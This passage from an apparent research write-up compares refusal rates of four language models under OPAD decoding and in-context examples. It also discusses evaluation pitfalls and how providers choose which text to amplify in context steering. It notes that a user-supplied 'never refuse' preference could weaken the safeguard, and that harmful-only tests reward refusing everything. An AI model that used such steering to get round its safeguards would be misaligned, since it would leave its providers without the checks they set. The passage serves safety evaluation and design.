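| Llama 3.2 1B | 15% | 59% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 43% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 14% | 44% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 16% | 41% | 64% |

OPAD increased refusals on all four models, but Halloran's examples worked better on three of them without changing decoding. The comparison favours his method somewhat, because the examples came from the same collection as the test requests. OPAD was also less reliable on models with extra safety training. On one such version of Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered the refusal rate from 45% to 37%.

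This test contained only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have earned a perfect score. Refusals also accounted for some of the apparent improvement in Context Steering's bias experiments. A test of amplified safety principles should therefore include harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, and compare the steered answers with those from a plain prompt containing the same principle.

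A provider can also choose which text to amplify. If both inputs contain the user's preference but only one contains the safety principle, the log ratio measures the effect of the safety principle. Steering then strengthens that principle and leaves the user's preference at the strength of an ordinary prompt. If instead both inputs contain the safety principle and only one contains the user's preference, users can control how strongly their preference applies, but a preference such as "never refuse" can still weaken the safeguard. A provider who offers that control would need to limit the steering strength and check the finished answer separately.
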